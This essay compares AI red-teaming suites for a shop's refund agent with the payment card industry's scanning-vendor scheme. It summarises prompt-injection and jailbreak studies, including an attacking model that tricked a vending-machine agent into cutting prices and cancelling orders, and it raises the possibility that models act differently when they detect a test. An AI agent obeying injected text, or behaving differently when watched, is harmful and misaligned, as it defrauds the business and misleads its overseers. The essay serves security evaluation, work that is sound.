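Adding Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, cut the success rate of precomputed attacks by about two thirds. It cut X-Teaming's by a fifth and made practically no difference to AutoDAN-Turbo's. A static scan would therefore have made the filter look more effective than it was against adaptive attacks. The two newer models did much better than DeepSeek's, but adaptive attacks still succeeded against them a fair number of times, even though static attacks almost never did. GLM-5.2 was weaker against AutoDAN-Turbo and Kimi K3 was weaker against X-Teaming, so a single adaptive attacker isn't enough to rank models either. Le and colleagues were promoting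 their own defence, which updates itself after each successful attack, so they had some interest in making fixed defences look bad.

Adaptive attackers can also fail. In *Agent Against Agent*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) built an attacking agent at Pennsylvania State University and gave it ten tries at each of 30 AgentDojo cases. Against GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, it succeeded in 53 percent of cases, while six fixed templates had succeeded between 0 and 2 percent of the time in an earlier study by the same four researchers. Against Claude Opus 4.5, the agent succeeded in only one of the 30 cases. Ten tries is a small number, but it was enough against most of the other models.

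### Whether automation is the problem

Nearly all the adaptive attackers described so far were programs. This suggests that an ordinary scan is weak because its attacks are fixed, not because it is automated, although there is evidence that people find things programs miss.

The best-known evidence comes from a contest that Nasr and colleagues ran alongside their automated attacks, with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Of the 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the automated search attempted, one run of the search succeeded in 69 percent, while the contestants as a group succeeded in all of them. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75 percent, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. On these figures, a company that hires one tester for a week might get no better results than it would from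 good software.

Human success rates are also hard to interpret because people choose what to attack and how hard to try. Contestants' submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 9.3 percent of the time without the PromptGuard filter and 23.8 percent with it. The rate with the filter was probably higher because different people made those submissions, or because the same people had practised, not because the filter helped the attackers.

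An older result has a similar weakness. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, found that people succeeded on more than 70 percent of HarmBench requests against defences that had kept automated attacks to single-digit success rates. The people could hold a conversation with the target, while the automated attacks had one message each, so the gap may be due more to the conversation than to having a human attacker.

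*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study in favour of automation. It covers 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges at Crucible, a practice site run by Dreadnode. Automated approaches succeeded in 69.5 percent of user-challenge pairs, compared with 47.6 percent for manual ones. A user who solved a challenge after 600 failures counts as one success in these figures. Only about 2 percent of individual attempts worked.

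The tasks probably did favour automation. Users were given sample code for connecting to the challenges through a programming interface, and there was no limit on failed attempts. One user made 37,698 attempts, whereas a real shop would presumably notice that many emails from one customer. Two of the 30 challenges were never solved by hand.

The way the researchers identified automation is a bigger problem. They first labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and sessions with ten or fewer as manual, then used a classifier and language models to sort the rest. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8. Someone who lost interest after five messages therefore counts as a manual failure. Mulla and colleagues point out a further bias, since people rarely write a script for a challenge they can solve by hand in minutes.

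Still, the automated success rate was higher in 25 of the 30 challenges, so the advantage doesn't come only from which challenges people chose to automate. Some of those rates are based on only one or two solutions. I wouldn't credit automation with the whole 22-point difference, but persistence clearly helped, and software makes it easy to keep trying.

The strongest recent result for automation comes from OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), a summary of work by Wallace and colleagues. It describes an attacking model trained against a group of defending models that were learning at the same time. In a copy of an earlier prompt-injection contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target, the model succeeded in 84 percent of scenarios and people in 13 percent. The human figure is an average, so it doesn't conflict with the 100 percent that Nasr and colleagues got by pooling all participants' results. It also isn't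 very hard to match, because GPT-5.5 did about as well when it wrote one attack without access to the target. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red never considers.

GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and to cancel another customer's order. The shop has to worry about similar attacks. However, OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use, so the shop doesn't get access to it by using Promptfoo, which also belongs to OpenAI.

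Skilled attackers are also getting harder to find. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, Kahn (2026) reports that in 2024 clever contestants could usually break even the best-protected models within about a day. Models are now much more robust, and attacking an agent takes more technical skill. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are both able and willing to do it. The company's latest contest offered $300,000 in prizes.

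### What attacking agents add to the suites

Some commercial suites now include an agent that plans the attack. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, describe Dreadnode's version, which chooses from more than 45 attacks, 450 transformations and 130 graders. The operator can ask it to try a different attack or work further on a partial failure. The agent saves labour because nobody has to write code to combine the pieces.

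It is less clear that the agent finds more faults. Its 85 percent success rate against Llama Scout has no point of comparison, because Dheekonda and colleagues didn't run a fixed list or a human expert against the same goals. Help Net Security adds that one model, Kimi 2.5, both wrote the attacks and graded them. Dheekonda told the site that skilled people are still better at long chains of reasoning and at social engineering that depends on context, and a good refund fraud probably involves both. The agent also sometimes refuses to build an attack because it judges the goal harmful. An operator should check for such refusals, since an untested goal could otherwise be mistaken for one that the target resisted.

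Independent evidence supports the general approach, but none exists for any commercial suite. Wang and colleagues built an agent that keeps notes on which methods worked and consults them on later targets. When they gave those notes to an older attack program running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, its successes against GPT-4o mini rose from 3 to 11 out of 21 test cases (14 to 52 percent). Building the notes cost about $20 in calls to the targets, not counting the subscription that ran the agent.

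Programs that search for attacks can vary widely in strength. *OpenRT* (2026) reports that X-Teaming succeeded 98.5 percent of the time against one model, while Rainbow Teaming, another automated search method, succeeded 0.5 percent of the time against the same model. The shop could ask a vendor to run its agent and its fixed list against the same target, with the same number of messages, and compare what each finds.

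### Targets that adapt to the test

The people who build and protect models read the public attacks that suites use. Training on those attacks, or filtering for them, can improve a scan's result much more than it improves security.

Nasr and colleagues report results for MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B that its developers trained to resist template-style prompt injections. Without any other defence, AgentDojo's template succeeded 35 percent of the time against the original model and 5 percent against the trained one, so a static scan would have shown a sevenfold improvement. But the search succeeded 100 percent of the time against the original and 96 percent against the trained one. The training still had some value, because it raised the median number of tries from 14 to 37.

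Old attacks also become less useful without anyone cheating. Wallace and colleagues replayed human attacks from a 2025 contest against GPT-5.6, and it resisted all of them. It resisted just over 50 to 89 percent of attacks in several other sets of attacks and scenarios held out of its training. They list the contest attacks as held out too, so the perfect result isn't evidence that OpenAI trained on them. Some of the other sets were harder because the researchers had deliberately reserved the strongest attacks for testing. The contest attacks were by then too easy to reveal the model's remaining weaknesses.

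Even an adaptive attacker can become a familiar test if the model is trained on its attacks. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red, and GPT-Red's average success rate against the model in the contest scenarios is now below 4 percent. That is progress against GPT-Red, but an attacker that uses different methods might succeed more often.

A model might also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. None of the studies discussed here measured how often this happens. The shop's test copy would offer clues, such as customers called Test User, round-numbered orders and 300 suspicious emails in an hour. The scan will understate the risk if these clues make the model more careful, but it could overstate the risk if the model is less careful because no real money seems to be at stake.

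The shop can test for this with attacks that worked on the unrepaired agent. It runs each one in the bare test copy and again in a copy with believable names, a normal order history and ordinary customer emails in between. If the attacks work noticeably more often in the realistic copy, the scan's figure for how often attacks succeed is too low.

### Holding back attacks the engineers haven't seen

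The shop can measure its own gap in much the same way. Before the repairs begin, someone who hasn't read the suite's 15 templates writes 15 new ones with the same goals and keeps them from the engineers. The tester then runs both sets before and after the repairs, with the same number of variants and attempts and the same grader. Suppose these are the results, counting a template as successful if any variant works:

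| | Suite's templates that worked | Held-back templates that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Before the repairs | 9 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| After the repairs | 0 of 15 | 5 of 15 |

The first row matters because new attacks might simply be better than the suite's. Here the two sets were equally successful against the old agent. After the repairs, the success rate is zero for the suite's templates and 33 percent for the others. If the repaired agent resisted both sets equally well, the chance that all five successes would fall in the held-back set is about 2 percent:

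(15 × 14 × 13 × 12 × 11) ÷ (30 × 29 × 28 × 27 × 26) ≈ 0.02

So the engineers have probably taught the agent more to refuse the suite's stories than to apply the refund policy. A single success in the held-back set would have been much weaker evidence of this, since it would have had an even chance of landing there. The board should see both the 33 percent and the zero.

Held-back templates are still fixed attacks, so the shop should also pay for some adaptive ones, from a hired tester or a suite that adjusts its attacks based on replies. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 tries, so 200 tries per goal is a reasonable budget. The tester should record how many tries the first success took, because a repair that raises that number from 14 to 37 has helped even if the attack still works eventually.

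Like the planted faults, the held-back set can be used for only one round, because the engineers will need to read the successful attacks to fix the agent.

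## How approved scanning vendors worked in the payment card industry

The shop was probably paying for scans before it had an AI agent. It takes card payments, so its bank can ask for proof that an approved scanning vendor has scanned its website within the past three months and found nothing serious. The payment card industry's standards council authorises these vendors. Merchants have to pass the scans and can choose who runs them, so the scheme's record is useful to anyone thinking of requiring AI scans.

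### The quarterly pass

Five card companies set up the Payment Card Industry (PCI) Security Standards Council in 2006. The council writes the security standard and approves the vendors, while banks and card companies decide what to do about merchants that don't comply.

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Vulnerability Scans & Approved Scanning Vendors* (2024) explains who needs a scan. Most merchants show compliance by filling in a self-assessment questionnaire, which comes in several versions for different kinds of business. Five of the merchant versions include the scans. The scans cover systems that anyone can reach from the internet, such as a shop's web server, and the merchant must pass one at least every three months.

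To pass, a merchant must have no faults ranked medium or high. In practice the threshold is 4.0 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software faults from 0 to 10. *Reasons for PCI Compliance Status*, a page by the scanning vendor Qualys, lists other grounds for automatic failure, including a database open to the internet, a default password, and software that its maker no longer supports. A fault that could only take the site offline doesn't cause a merchant to fail, presumably because the scheme exists to protect card data.

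In *Vulnerability Management for PCI DSS*, Young contrasts these external scans, which have an outside tester and a fixed pass mark, with scans of a company's internal systems. The company's own qualified staff can run the internal scans, and the company deals with each fault according to the risk it has assigned.

A merchant that fails a scan can fix the faults and scan again, or dispute the findings. SAINT's *ASV Attestations* gives three grounds for a dispute: the fault doesn't exist, another control removes the risk, or the severity score is wrong. According to Tenable's *Disputes*, a certified security engineer then accepts or rejects the dispute. Merchants need a way to challenge findings because scanners raise false alarms, but the engineer works for the vendor the merchant is paying.

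Much of the standard covers things a scanner cannot check. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2019), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, reviewed the 340 questions in the most comprehensive merchant questionnaire and judged that a scanner could automatically check 31 of them. The bank largely relies on the merchant's own answers to the rest, unless the merchant is big enough to need an on-site audit, usually because it handles more than a million card transactions a year.

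### How vendors get on the list

The council also tests the vendors. Its *Become an ASV* page describes a remote test on a network that imitates a typical customer's and contains deliberately planted weaknesses. Before the scan, a council representative poses as a client on the phone to check that the vendor can work out which systems to include. Equifax's scan of the wrong directory shows why this matters. The vendor then scans the network and submits its reports for evaluation. An applicant that fails can pay to try again, but after three failures the council may impose a waiting period or refuse another test.

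Approved vendors have to repeat the test every year. Under the council's *Qualification Requirements for Approved Scanning Vendors* (2017), a vendor that hasn't passed within 30 days of its renewal date appears in red on the public list, but it can normally keep scanning customers while it fixes the problem. After 90 days the council removes the vendor from the list. The council states on its *Approved Scanning Vendors* page that approval is not an endorsement.

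To limit conflicts of interest, the 2017 rules bar a vendor from scanning a company that it controls or has invested in, and from offering a customer gifts to win the work. If the customer uses the vendor's own security products, the vendor has to disclose that with the scan report.

But the merchant still chooses and pays the vendor. The council's 2024 guide advises merchants to contact several vendors and pick a suitable one. Under the 2017 rules, a vendor's yearly renewal also depends partly on satisfactory customer feedback. This should help the council catch careless vendors if customers notice the carelessness. But a customer who only wanted a certificate may be more likely to complain about a vendor that found too many problems.

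### A vendor's complaint in 2007

Jeremiah Grossman, founder of WhiteHat Security, had described this problem a decade earlier, when his company was one of 135 approved vendors. "The entire system seems to be set up not to find vulnerabilities," he told Vaas (2007) in *Security Experts*. Some of his customers had wanted to argue about the severity of a fault because they needed to pass. WhiteHat sent them to another vendor it expected to be easier on them.

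Grossman had a commercial interest in criticising cheap rivals, but his account of sending customers elsewhere is more believable because it is also an admission. Rich Mogull, an independent consultant, similarly told Vaas that companies openly threatened to switch to a vendor who would pass them. Mogull also thought the standard was improving security despite its flaws, and gave the example of big retailers that had begun encrypting data from their payment terminals.

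Bob Russo, the council's general manager, replied that vendors had to pass an "arduous" test of their scanning tools. He also said that the council didn't do forensics, so it couldn't investigate a vendor whose certified customer was later breached. His reply didn't answer Grossman's main objection, because a vendor could do well on the yearly test, when its own approval depended on what it found, and still be lenient with paying customers.

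The council tightened the rules afterwards. It published its first *ASV Program Guide* (2010) three years after the complaint. By 2017, vendors had to keep their scan records for at least three years, and the council could audit them and revoke approval for poor work.

### Six services and a shop with 35 faults

Rahaman and colleagues tested the service that paying customers got. They built a working online shop from OpenCart, free software that real merchants use, and planted 35 faults in it. Six concerned stored data, such as card numbers kept in plain text, which no outside scan can detect. The scanners were supposed to cover the other 29, and 26 of those were serious enough that the rules required the shop to fix them before it could get a certificate.

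The researchers then signed up with six scanning services as ordinary customers. Four were approved vendors and two weren't, but some website owners used unapproved services anyway. After each scan, the researchers repaired only what the service required and ordered another, repeating this until they received a certificate. Then they counted the remaining faults. This is a better test than counting detections alone, because the bank relies on the certificate.

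| Service | Price per year | Approved | Faults found, of 29 | Faults repaired before the certificate | Must-fix faults remaining | Remaining faults the service had found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner1 | $2,995 | Yes | 17 | 10 | 16 | 5 |
| Scanner2 | $2,190 | Yes | 21 | 21 | 7 | 0 |
| Scanner3 | $804 | No | 7 | 3 | 22 | 2 |
| Scanner4 | $495 | Yes | 17 | 10 | 16 | 5 |
| Scanner5 | $250 | Yes | 16 | 13 | 13 | 1 |
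| Scanner6 | $236 | No | 16 | 9 | 16 | 5 |

The last two columns come from counting entries in the study's results table. They leave out one firewall test, which is counted inconsistently in the study's totals.

Rahaman and colleagues write in their abstract that none of the six services fully complied with the council's scanning guidelines, but in the body of the paper they write that five did not. The results support both figures, depending on whether missing a fault counts as non-compliance. All six services certified the shop while it still had must-fix faults. Five of them did so after finding at least one of those faults, while Scanner2 had missed all seven that remained.

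Scanner1 and Scanner4 have identical results because Scanner4 runs its scans on Scanner1's system, though it charges a sixth of the price. The approved vendors did better on average than the unapproved ones, but there were too few services to conclude much from this. The unapproved Scanner6 found as many faults as the approved Scanner5.

The services also differed in which faults they caught.

| Planted fault | Services that found it | Services that certified the shop with the fault still there |
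|---|---|---|
| Default password on the database | 6 | 0 |
| Browsable file directories | 6 | 0 |
| Database open to the internet | 6 | 4 |
| Outdated remote-login software | 4 | 2 |
| Security certificate for the wrong domain name | 4 | 5 |
| Default password on the database's administration page | 1 | 5 |
| No protection against forged requests from other sites | 1 | 5 |
| Login pages that accept database commands | 0 | 6 |
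| Customer profiles that accept hostile scripts | 0 | 6 |
| Passwords sent without encryption | 0 | 6 |

The scheme did worst on the open database. All six services detected it and the guidelines call for an automatic failure, but four listed it as a minor or informational finding and issued the certificate. The scheme did nearly as badly on the administration page's default password, which only Scanner6 found, and Scanner6 didn't require a repair.

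### Missing a fault and overlooking one

Leniency doesn't fully explain these results. The shop's traffic records showed that the services tried attacks with database commands and hostile scripts but failed. Sending more requests didn't reliably find more faults. The system behind Scanner1 and Scanner4 sent 147,038 requests and found 17 faults, while Scanner2 sent 64,033 and found 21.

Rahaman and colleagues also tested four general website scanners on seven faults that the certifying services had missed. Two were commercial products from the companies behind Scanner2 and Scanner5, and neither found any of the faults. The two free scanners found one each. These programs don't issue certificates, so nobody had a reason to make them lenient. The faults were probably hard to find from outside, as earlier trials of web scanners suggest.

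If a scanning service finds a fault and certifies the shop anyway, the difficulty of detecting the fault can't be the reason. The service may have been lenient, or it may have judged the fault's severity differently. The second explanation is plausible for Scanner5, which overlooked only that the shop revealed details of its server software. It is much less plausible when the fault is a database that anyone on the internet can try to log in to.

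A strict service also makes more work for its customers. Scanner2 wrongly reported that one page accepted database commands, because the page stored any input it received so that it could reload after a customer changed currency. The researchers had to rewrite code that had no flaw before Scanner2 would certify the shop. A merchant in that position might well look for another vendor the next year.

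### Checking 1,203 real shops

In May 2019, Rahaman and colleagues checked 1,203 websites that took card payments. They wrote their own light scanner to avoid disrupting live shops. It ran only 17 of the 29 tests and left out anything that required crawling the site or sending it hostile text. When they checked its findings on 100 of the sites by hand, they found one false alarm.

The scanner found at least one must-fix fault on 1,031 of the sites, or 86 percent. That figure depends a good deal on one test, which found that 760 sites loaded program code from elsewhere without checking that nobody had altered it. Only one of the six services had reported this fault on the test shop, and an attacker would have to do some work to exploit it. Without that test, between 43 and 66 percent of the sites would still have failed. The lower figure is the share with two or more must-fix faults, at least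 one of which must be something else. The upper figure adds the 271 failing sites without this fault, assuming each had only one must-fix fault.

It is also uncertain how many of these shops had passed a scan. Rahaman and colleagues assume that most had, because banks require it. But some of the 1,203 may have sent customers to a payment provider's page or embedded the provider's form in their own page, and the questionnaire for such shops didn't include scans until version 4 of the standard, which came later. Others may have failed a scan without their bank noticing.

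Some of the results favour the scans. Three of the test shop's faults had been fixed by the time any service certified it. Two of these, the default database password and the browsable directories, were not found on any of the 1,203 sites. The third, an obsolete server setting, was found on 4 percent. By comparison, 14 percent sent passwords or other sensitive data without encryption, a fault no service had caught on the test shop. Perhaps default database passwords are rare for other reasons, and the light scanner may have missed some browsable directories. Still, this pattern is what one would expect if merchants fix the faults their scanning service requires them to fix and few others.

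### The council's response

Rahaman and colleagues sent their paper to the council. They report that a member told them the council had passed it on to the companies that run its test networks. The member also said the council was already constantly changing the planted faults, among other steps, to stop vendors from gaming the yearly test, and that it regularly warned vendors or removed them from the list because of customer feedback.

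The member also said that some faults are hard to test for on a live website because a scan must not disrupt it. The researchers had run into the same problem, but it excuses only part of what they found. One service sent 147,038 requests in about three hours, which isn't an especially light load, and a service that has already found an open database can fail the shop without sending any more requests.

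Since then, version 4 of the standard has extended the scans to shops that redirect customers to a payment provider or embed its payment form. The council says criminals were attacking such shops "at alarming rates". More merchants now have to be scanned, but they still choose their own vendors. None of the studies covered here repeated the 2019 test on current services, so it isn't clear whether the certificates have become stricter.

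### When the buyer only needs a pass

Merchants who only wanted a certificate had an incentive to choose a lenient vendor. Scanner2 cost $2,190 a year and required the researchers to repair 21 faults, while Scanner5, which was also approved, cost $250 and required 13 repairs. A merchant worried about thieves has a reason to pay for Scanner2, but one who only wants to satisfy the bank can choose Scanner5, save $1,940 a year, make eight fewer repairs, and still get a valid certificate. If enough merchants do this, strict vendors have to relax their standards or lose business.

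The six services don't prove that this happened, since researchers can't observe why a vendor set its rules as it did, but studies of other certificates provide some evidence. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) examined websites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe, a company that websites paid to certify them. Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The seal was easy to get, and the sites with the most to gain from looking trustworthy were the keenest to have it, so the difference presumably doesn't mean that the seal made sites less honest.

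That study concerned privacy and honest dealing more than security faults. *Clubbing Seals* (Van Goethem, Piessens and colleagues, 2014) examined seals that certify a website's security and found that the companies selling them had approved obviously insecure sites. The seals could also help attackers, because some disappeared when a site failed a scan, so anyone watching could learn which sites had a fault worth looking for.

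Neither study changed who paid the certifier, so neither can show what would happen if someone else paid. An experiment on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat comes much closer to showing this. Factories there had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their emissions. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that these auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the real emissions were higher.

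For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other teams to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent, and the factories then cut their pollution.

This is strong evidence that auditors respond to how they are hired and paid. It doesn't show which change mattered most, because every factory in the group got all the changes. An auditor who knows that someone may repeat the measurement has a reason to be honest even if the factory is paying. The comparison with scanning is also imperfect, because a dishonest auditor can just write down a lower number, while a scanner has to be able to find a fault before anyone can hide it. Random assignment might have stopped four services from overlooking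 the open database, but it wouldn't have helped them find the login pages that accept database commands.

### What AI suites could borrow

The easiest part of the scheme to copy is its testing of the scanning vendors. A laboratory could plant faults in copies of a support agent, run each suite against them, and publish the results. It would need to change the faults often, for the same reason the shop needs new ones after each round. It should also follow Rahaman and colleagues' procedure and repair only the faults that make the agent fail, until the suite passes it. Otherwise a suite could detect a serious fault, list it as informational, and get full credit.

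The pass mark would be much harder to copy. A card scanner can look up a known software fault's severity score in a public database that other scanners also use. AI has no agreed list of faults and severities. A refund on day 45 is a fault at this shop but normal service at one with a 60-day policy, and telling someone where a parcel is may be harmless or a breach of privacy, depending on who asked. Promptfoo lets operators set their own severities, which is reasonable for internal work but would make a shared pass mark meaningless. A shared list might have to classify faults by what the agent did, such as paying money or disclosing a customer's address, instead of by the type of attack.

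An agent's answers vary from one attempt to the next, whereas a database is either open to the internet or it isn't. A finding of "no medium or high faults" for an agent would therefore need to include the number of attempts and the grader's error rates.

The three-month interval doesn't fit an agent very well either. Any change to the agent can make a scan out of date, so a rule for agents would probably have to require a new scan after each change, plus regular scans in case the supplier changes the model without telling the shop. The council recommends scanning more often than its minimum.

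An AI suite, however, can attack more freely than a card scan. The shop can give it a test copy of the agent with a stand-in refund tool, so the suite can send hostile text without upsetting real customers. But somebody then has to check that the copy matches the live agent, whereas a card scan tests the website customers use.

The biggest difference is who runs the test. A merchant has to get its card scan from an outside company with a fixed pass mark. With a downloaded suite, an organization's own staff choose the attacks, the grader and the severities, and they can rerun the scan until they like the result. In that respect, the suite resembles the internal scans that Young describes. That is fine for an organization trying to find its own faults, but if it shows the report to a customer as assurance, the conflict of interest is worse than the one Grossman complained about.

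A large customer could fix some of this without waiting for a standards council. It could choose and pay the tester itself, then account for the fee when negotiating the contract. Or it could repeat some of the measurements, as was done in Gujarat, by picking 30 of the shop's 300 attempts at random and having someone else rerun them on the same version of the agent. If the shop had reported no successes but had actually seen 44, and those attacks still worked when repeated, the chance that none of the 30 reruns would succeed is less than 1 percent.

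## What breaches at certified companies do and do not show

People who call security certificates compliance theatre often point to companies that were breached while certified. Three well-documented examples are the supermarket chain Hannaford, the card processor Heartland Payment Systems and the retailer Target. All three had passed the payment card industry's full assessment, in which an approved assessor checks a company against the whole security standard. The quarterly scan is only one item in that standard, which had over 225 requirements in 2009.

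Companies passed this thorough check and still lost millions of card numbers. The three cases show some of the ways a certificate can mislead, but they can't support the broad conclusion that a clean scan of an AI agent is worthless.

### Hannaford and Heartland

According to the US Department of Justice's indictment *United States of America v. Albert Gonzalez* (2009), hackers attacked a company related to Hannaford in early November 2007 using SQL injection, which means entering database commands into a web page that passes them on to its database. They later placed malware on Hannaford's own network. The malware ran on servers that supported every store and copied card data as customers paid, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Do the Payment Card Industry Data Standards Reduce Cybercrime?* (2010), the record of a March 2009 hearing. The theft lasted from 7 December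 to 10 March and exposed about 4.2 million card numbers, according to Digital Transactions' *Hannaford Bros. Was in Compliance with PCI When Hacked*.

On 27 February 2008, Hannaford learned that criminals were using card numbers stolen from its network. On 28 February, it received its yearly certificate.

The store servers handled card data, so the standard applied to them. It isn't clear whether the assessment also covered the related company where the attack began. Hannaford lost its certificate immediately after the breach and started working to get a new one, Supermarket News reported. Its spokeswoman couldn't tell Digital Transactions who the assessor was.

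*Heartland Payment Systems* (Cheney, 2010) gives the account of Heartland's chief executive, Robert Carr. The attackers got into the company's corporate network through a flaw in a web form whose code was eight years old. Yearly internal and external audits had all missed the flaw. The indictment dates the attack to 26 December 2007. The hackers hid in the corporate network for almost six months while they tried to reach the separate network that processed payments. They eventually stole more than 130 million card numbers.

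In April 2008, Heartland received its last certificate before the breach was discovered. The hackers had already been inside its corporate network for four months. They reached the payment system in May, according to a company statement quoted in *Three processors breached all claim to have been compliant* (2009). Carr concluded that auditors need a scope wide enough to notice when someone could reach the payment network through another network.

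After Heartland announced the breach in January 2009, Visa took it off the list of compliant processors but let it keep operating under restrictions, according to Electronic Payments International. Heartland passed a new assessment on 30 April and returned to the list. Electronic Payments International also reported that Heartland's first-quarter transaction volume was up 17.4 percent, so the breach doesn't seem to have driven many merchants away.

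Much less is known about what happened to the assessors. A copy of Visa's list on the BreachExchange mailing list names Trustwave as the assessor of both Heartland and RBS WorldPay, another processor that was breached. This might reflect careless work, or it might be expected of any firm that assessed a large share of processors. When the House committee asked what liability an assessor has if a certified company is breached, Bob Russo of the card industry's standards council answered that the standards assign none and that the council had no special insight into private contracts.

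### Target

Target received its certificate in September 2013. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs the breach from press reports and expert analyses, so some details are uncertain. Attackers used infected emails to steal a login from Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration contractor that billed Target electronically. They entered Target's network on 12 November and had malware on most of its checkout terminals by the end of the month. At the time of the report, nobody had publicly established how they got from their point of entry to the terminals.

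The billing system wasn't technically part of the payment system. Target said in its annual report that the assessor had found "the portion of our network that handles payment card information" to be compliant. The standard required a second login step, such as a code sent to a phone, for remote access to that portion. According to a former manager, Target rarely required this step from minor contractors.

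Target's security software raised alerts when the attackers installed programs to send the data out, but staff didn't act on them and had not let the software delete malware automatically. No assessor could have observed that in September. Target learned of the breach from the Justice Department on 12 December. The attackers stole 40 million card numbers and the personal details of up to 70 million customers. The Congressional Research Service's *The Target and Other Financial Data Breaches* puts Target's reported costs at $248 million. The Senate report doesn't cover what happened to the certificate or the assessor.

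| Company | Attackers first got in | Attackers reached card data | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hannaford | Early November 2007, at a related company | By 7 December 2007 | 28 February 2008 |
| Heartland | 26 December 2007, on the corporate network | May 2008 | April 2008 |
| Target | 12 November 2013, with a contractor's login | 15–28 November 2013 | September 2013 |

In all three cases, the attackers started somewhere other than the payment network. Equifax scanned the wrong directory by mistake, but the boundary of Target's assessment was deliberate. Limiting an assessment to the systems that handle card data is reasonable if somebody also tests whether an intruder can get into those systems from outside. The shop would make a similar mistake if its scan left out the courier's tracking service, whose text the agent also reads.

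### "Never compliant when breached"

At the 2009 hearing, Russo gave the card industry's reply to all such cases: "we have never found a breached entity to have been in full compliance" at the time of a breach. Joseph Majka, Visa's head of fraud control, testified that in every case Visa's review had found gaps that contributed to the breach. Ellen Richey, Visa's chief enterprise risk officer, had made the same claim at a company event that month, according to Visa.

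The evidence came from forensic investigations after each breach. The council kept no breach statistics, and Russo relied on what the card companies and breached firms had told it. The card companies weren't neutral, since they had created the standard and could fine merchants for breaking it. The committee asked Russo to explain exactly how Heartland had failed to comply. In his written reply, he compared a certificate to a single frame of a film and cited a Verizon report in which 95 percent of breached organizations lacked effective network monitoring, but he didn't name a requirement that Heartland had failed.

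Even if the claim is true, it is weak evidence that compliance prevents breaches, because few companies would pass such an inspection. Suppose a well-run company has a 99.5 percent chance of meeting each of 225 requirements on any given day, and that the requirements are independent of one another. The chance that it meets all of them is

0.995^225 ≈ 0.32

About two thirds of such companies would therefore fail on a randomly chosen day, whether or not anyone had attacked them. Investigators who spend weeks at a breached company, knowing that something went wrong, will nearly always find a gap. To learn whether gaps cause breaches, they would have to inspect unbreached companies just as closely. Verizon's 95 percent has the same problem without a comparable figure for organizations that weren't breached.

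Russo compared the certificate to a fire inspection. An inspector finds working smoke detectors, but three months later the batteries are dead and the house burns down. The comparison fits Target reasonably well, since the alerts it ignored came after the assessment. It doesn't fit Heartland, whose web form was already flawed each year when the company passed its assessment. Either the flaw broke the standard and Heartland was non-compliant when it was certified, or a compliant company could have had the same flaw. Heartland also said it had made no significant changes between certification and the attack on its payment system, although it had an obvious interest in saying so.

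The comparison helps even less with Hannaford, which received its certificate while malware was stealing card numbers. Either a company can meet the standard during such a theft, or the assessor was wrong to find that Hannaford met it.

The standard did have at least one gap relevant to these thefts. It required companies to encrypt card data that crossed public networks but not data on their private ones. Michael Jones, chief information officer of the retailer Michaels, told the committee that Heartland's malware "wouldn't have mattered" if the data had been encrypted. Russo answered that other requirements should have stopped the theft or raised an alarm, and that many merchants couldn't afford to encrypt everything.

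The industry's reply also supports the standard but gives customers a reason to doubt the certificate, which is all they see when deciding whether to trust a company. If every certified company that suffered a breach had really been non-compliant, then the certificates were a poor guide to who was following the standard.

Still, Russo was right that a certificate describes one date and one scope. A company that sells AI scans could say the same of its scan after a fraudster tricks the shop's agent, and something usually will have changed since then. But the shop can check whether a change was to blame in a way Heartland couldn't. If it kept a copy of the exact agent it scanned, it can replay the fraudster's emails against that copy. If they work, the scan missed the fault. If they repeatedly fail, a later change probably introduced it. The shop may be unable to run this check if the model's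 supplier has withdrawn that version, so it should ask how long old versions will stay available.

### Why counting breached companies isn't enough

According to Visa, about 90 percent of large US merchants had validated their compliance by March 2009. If certification had no effect, about 90 percent of the large merchants that suffered breaches would have been certified. We should therefore expect several famous breaches at certified companies even if certification helps a good deal.

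The relevant evidence is how often certified companies suffer breaches compared with similar uncertified companies. This table uses invented figures for 10,000 firms over one year.

| Invented example | Firms | Breached | Breach rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All certified firms | 9,000 | 180 | 2% |
| All uncertified firms | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| Certified, with security staff | 7,200 | 72 | 1% |
| Certified, without security staff | 1,800 | 108 | 6% |
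| Uncertified, with security staff | 200 | 2 | 1% |
| Uncertified, without security staff | 800 | 48 | 6% |

In the last four rows, certified and uncertified firms with the same staffing have the same breach rate, so the certificate made no difference here. Certified firms had a 60 percent lower breach rate in the first two rows because more of them had security staff, not because certification prevented breaches. They also made up 180 of the 230 breached firms, or 78 percent, but that share alone does not show that certificates are useless.

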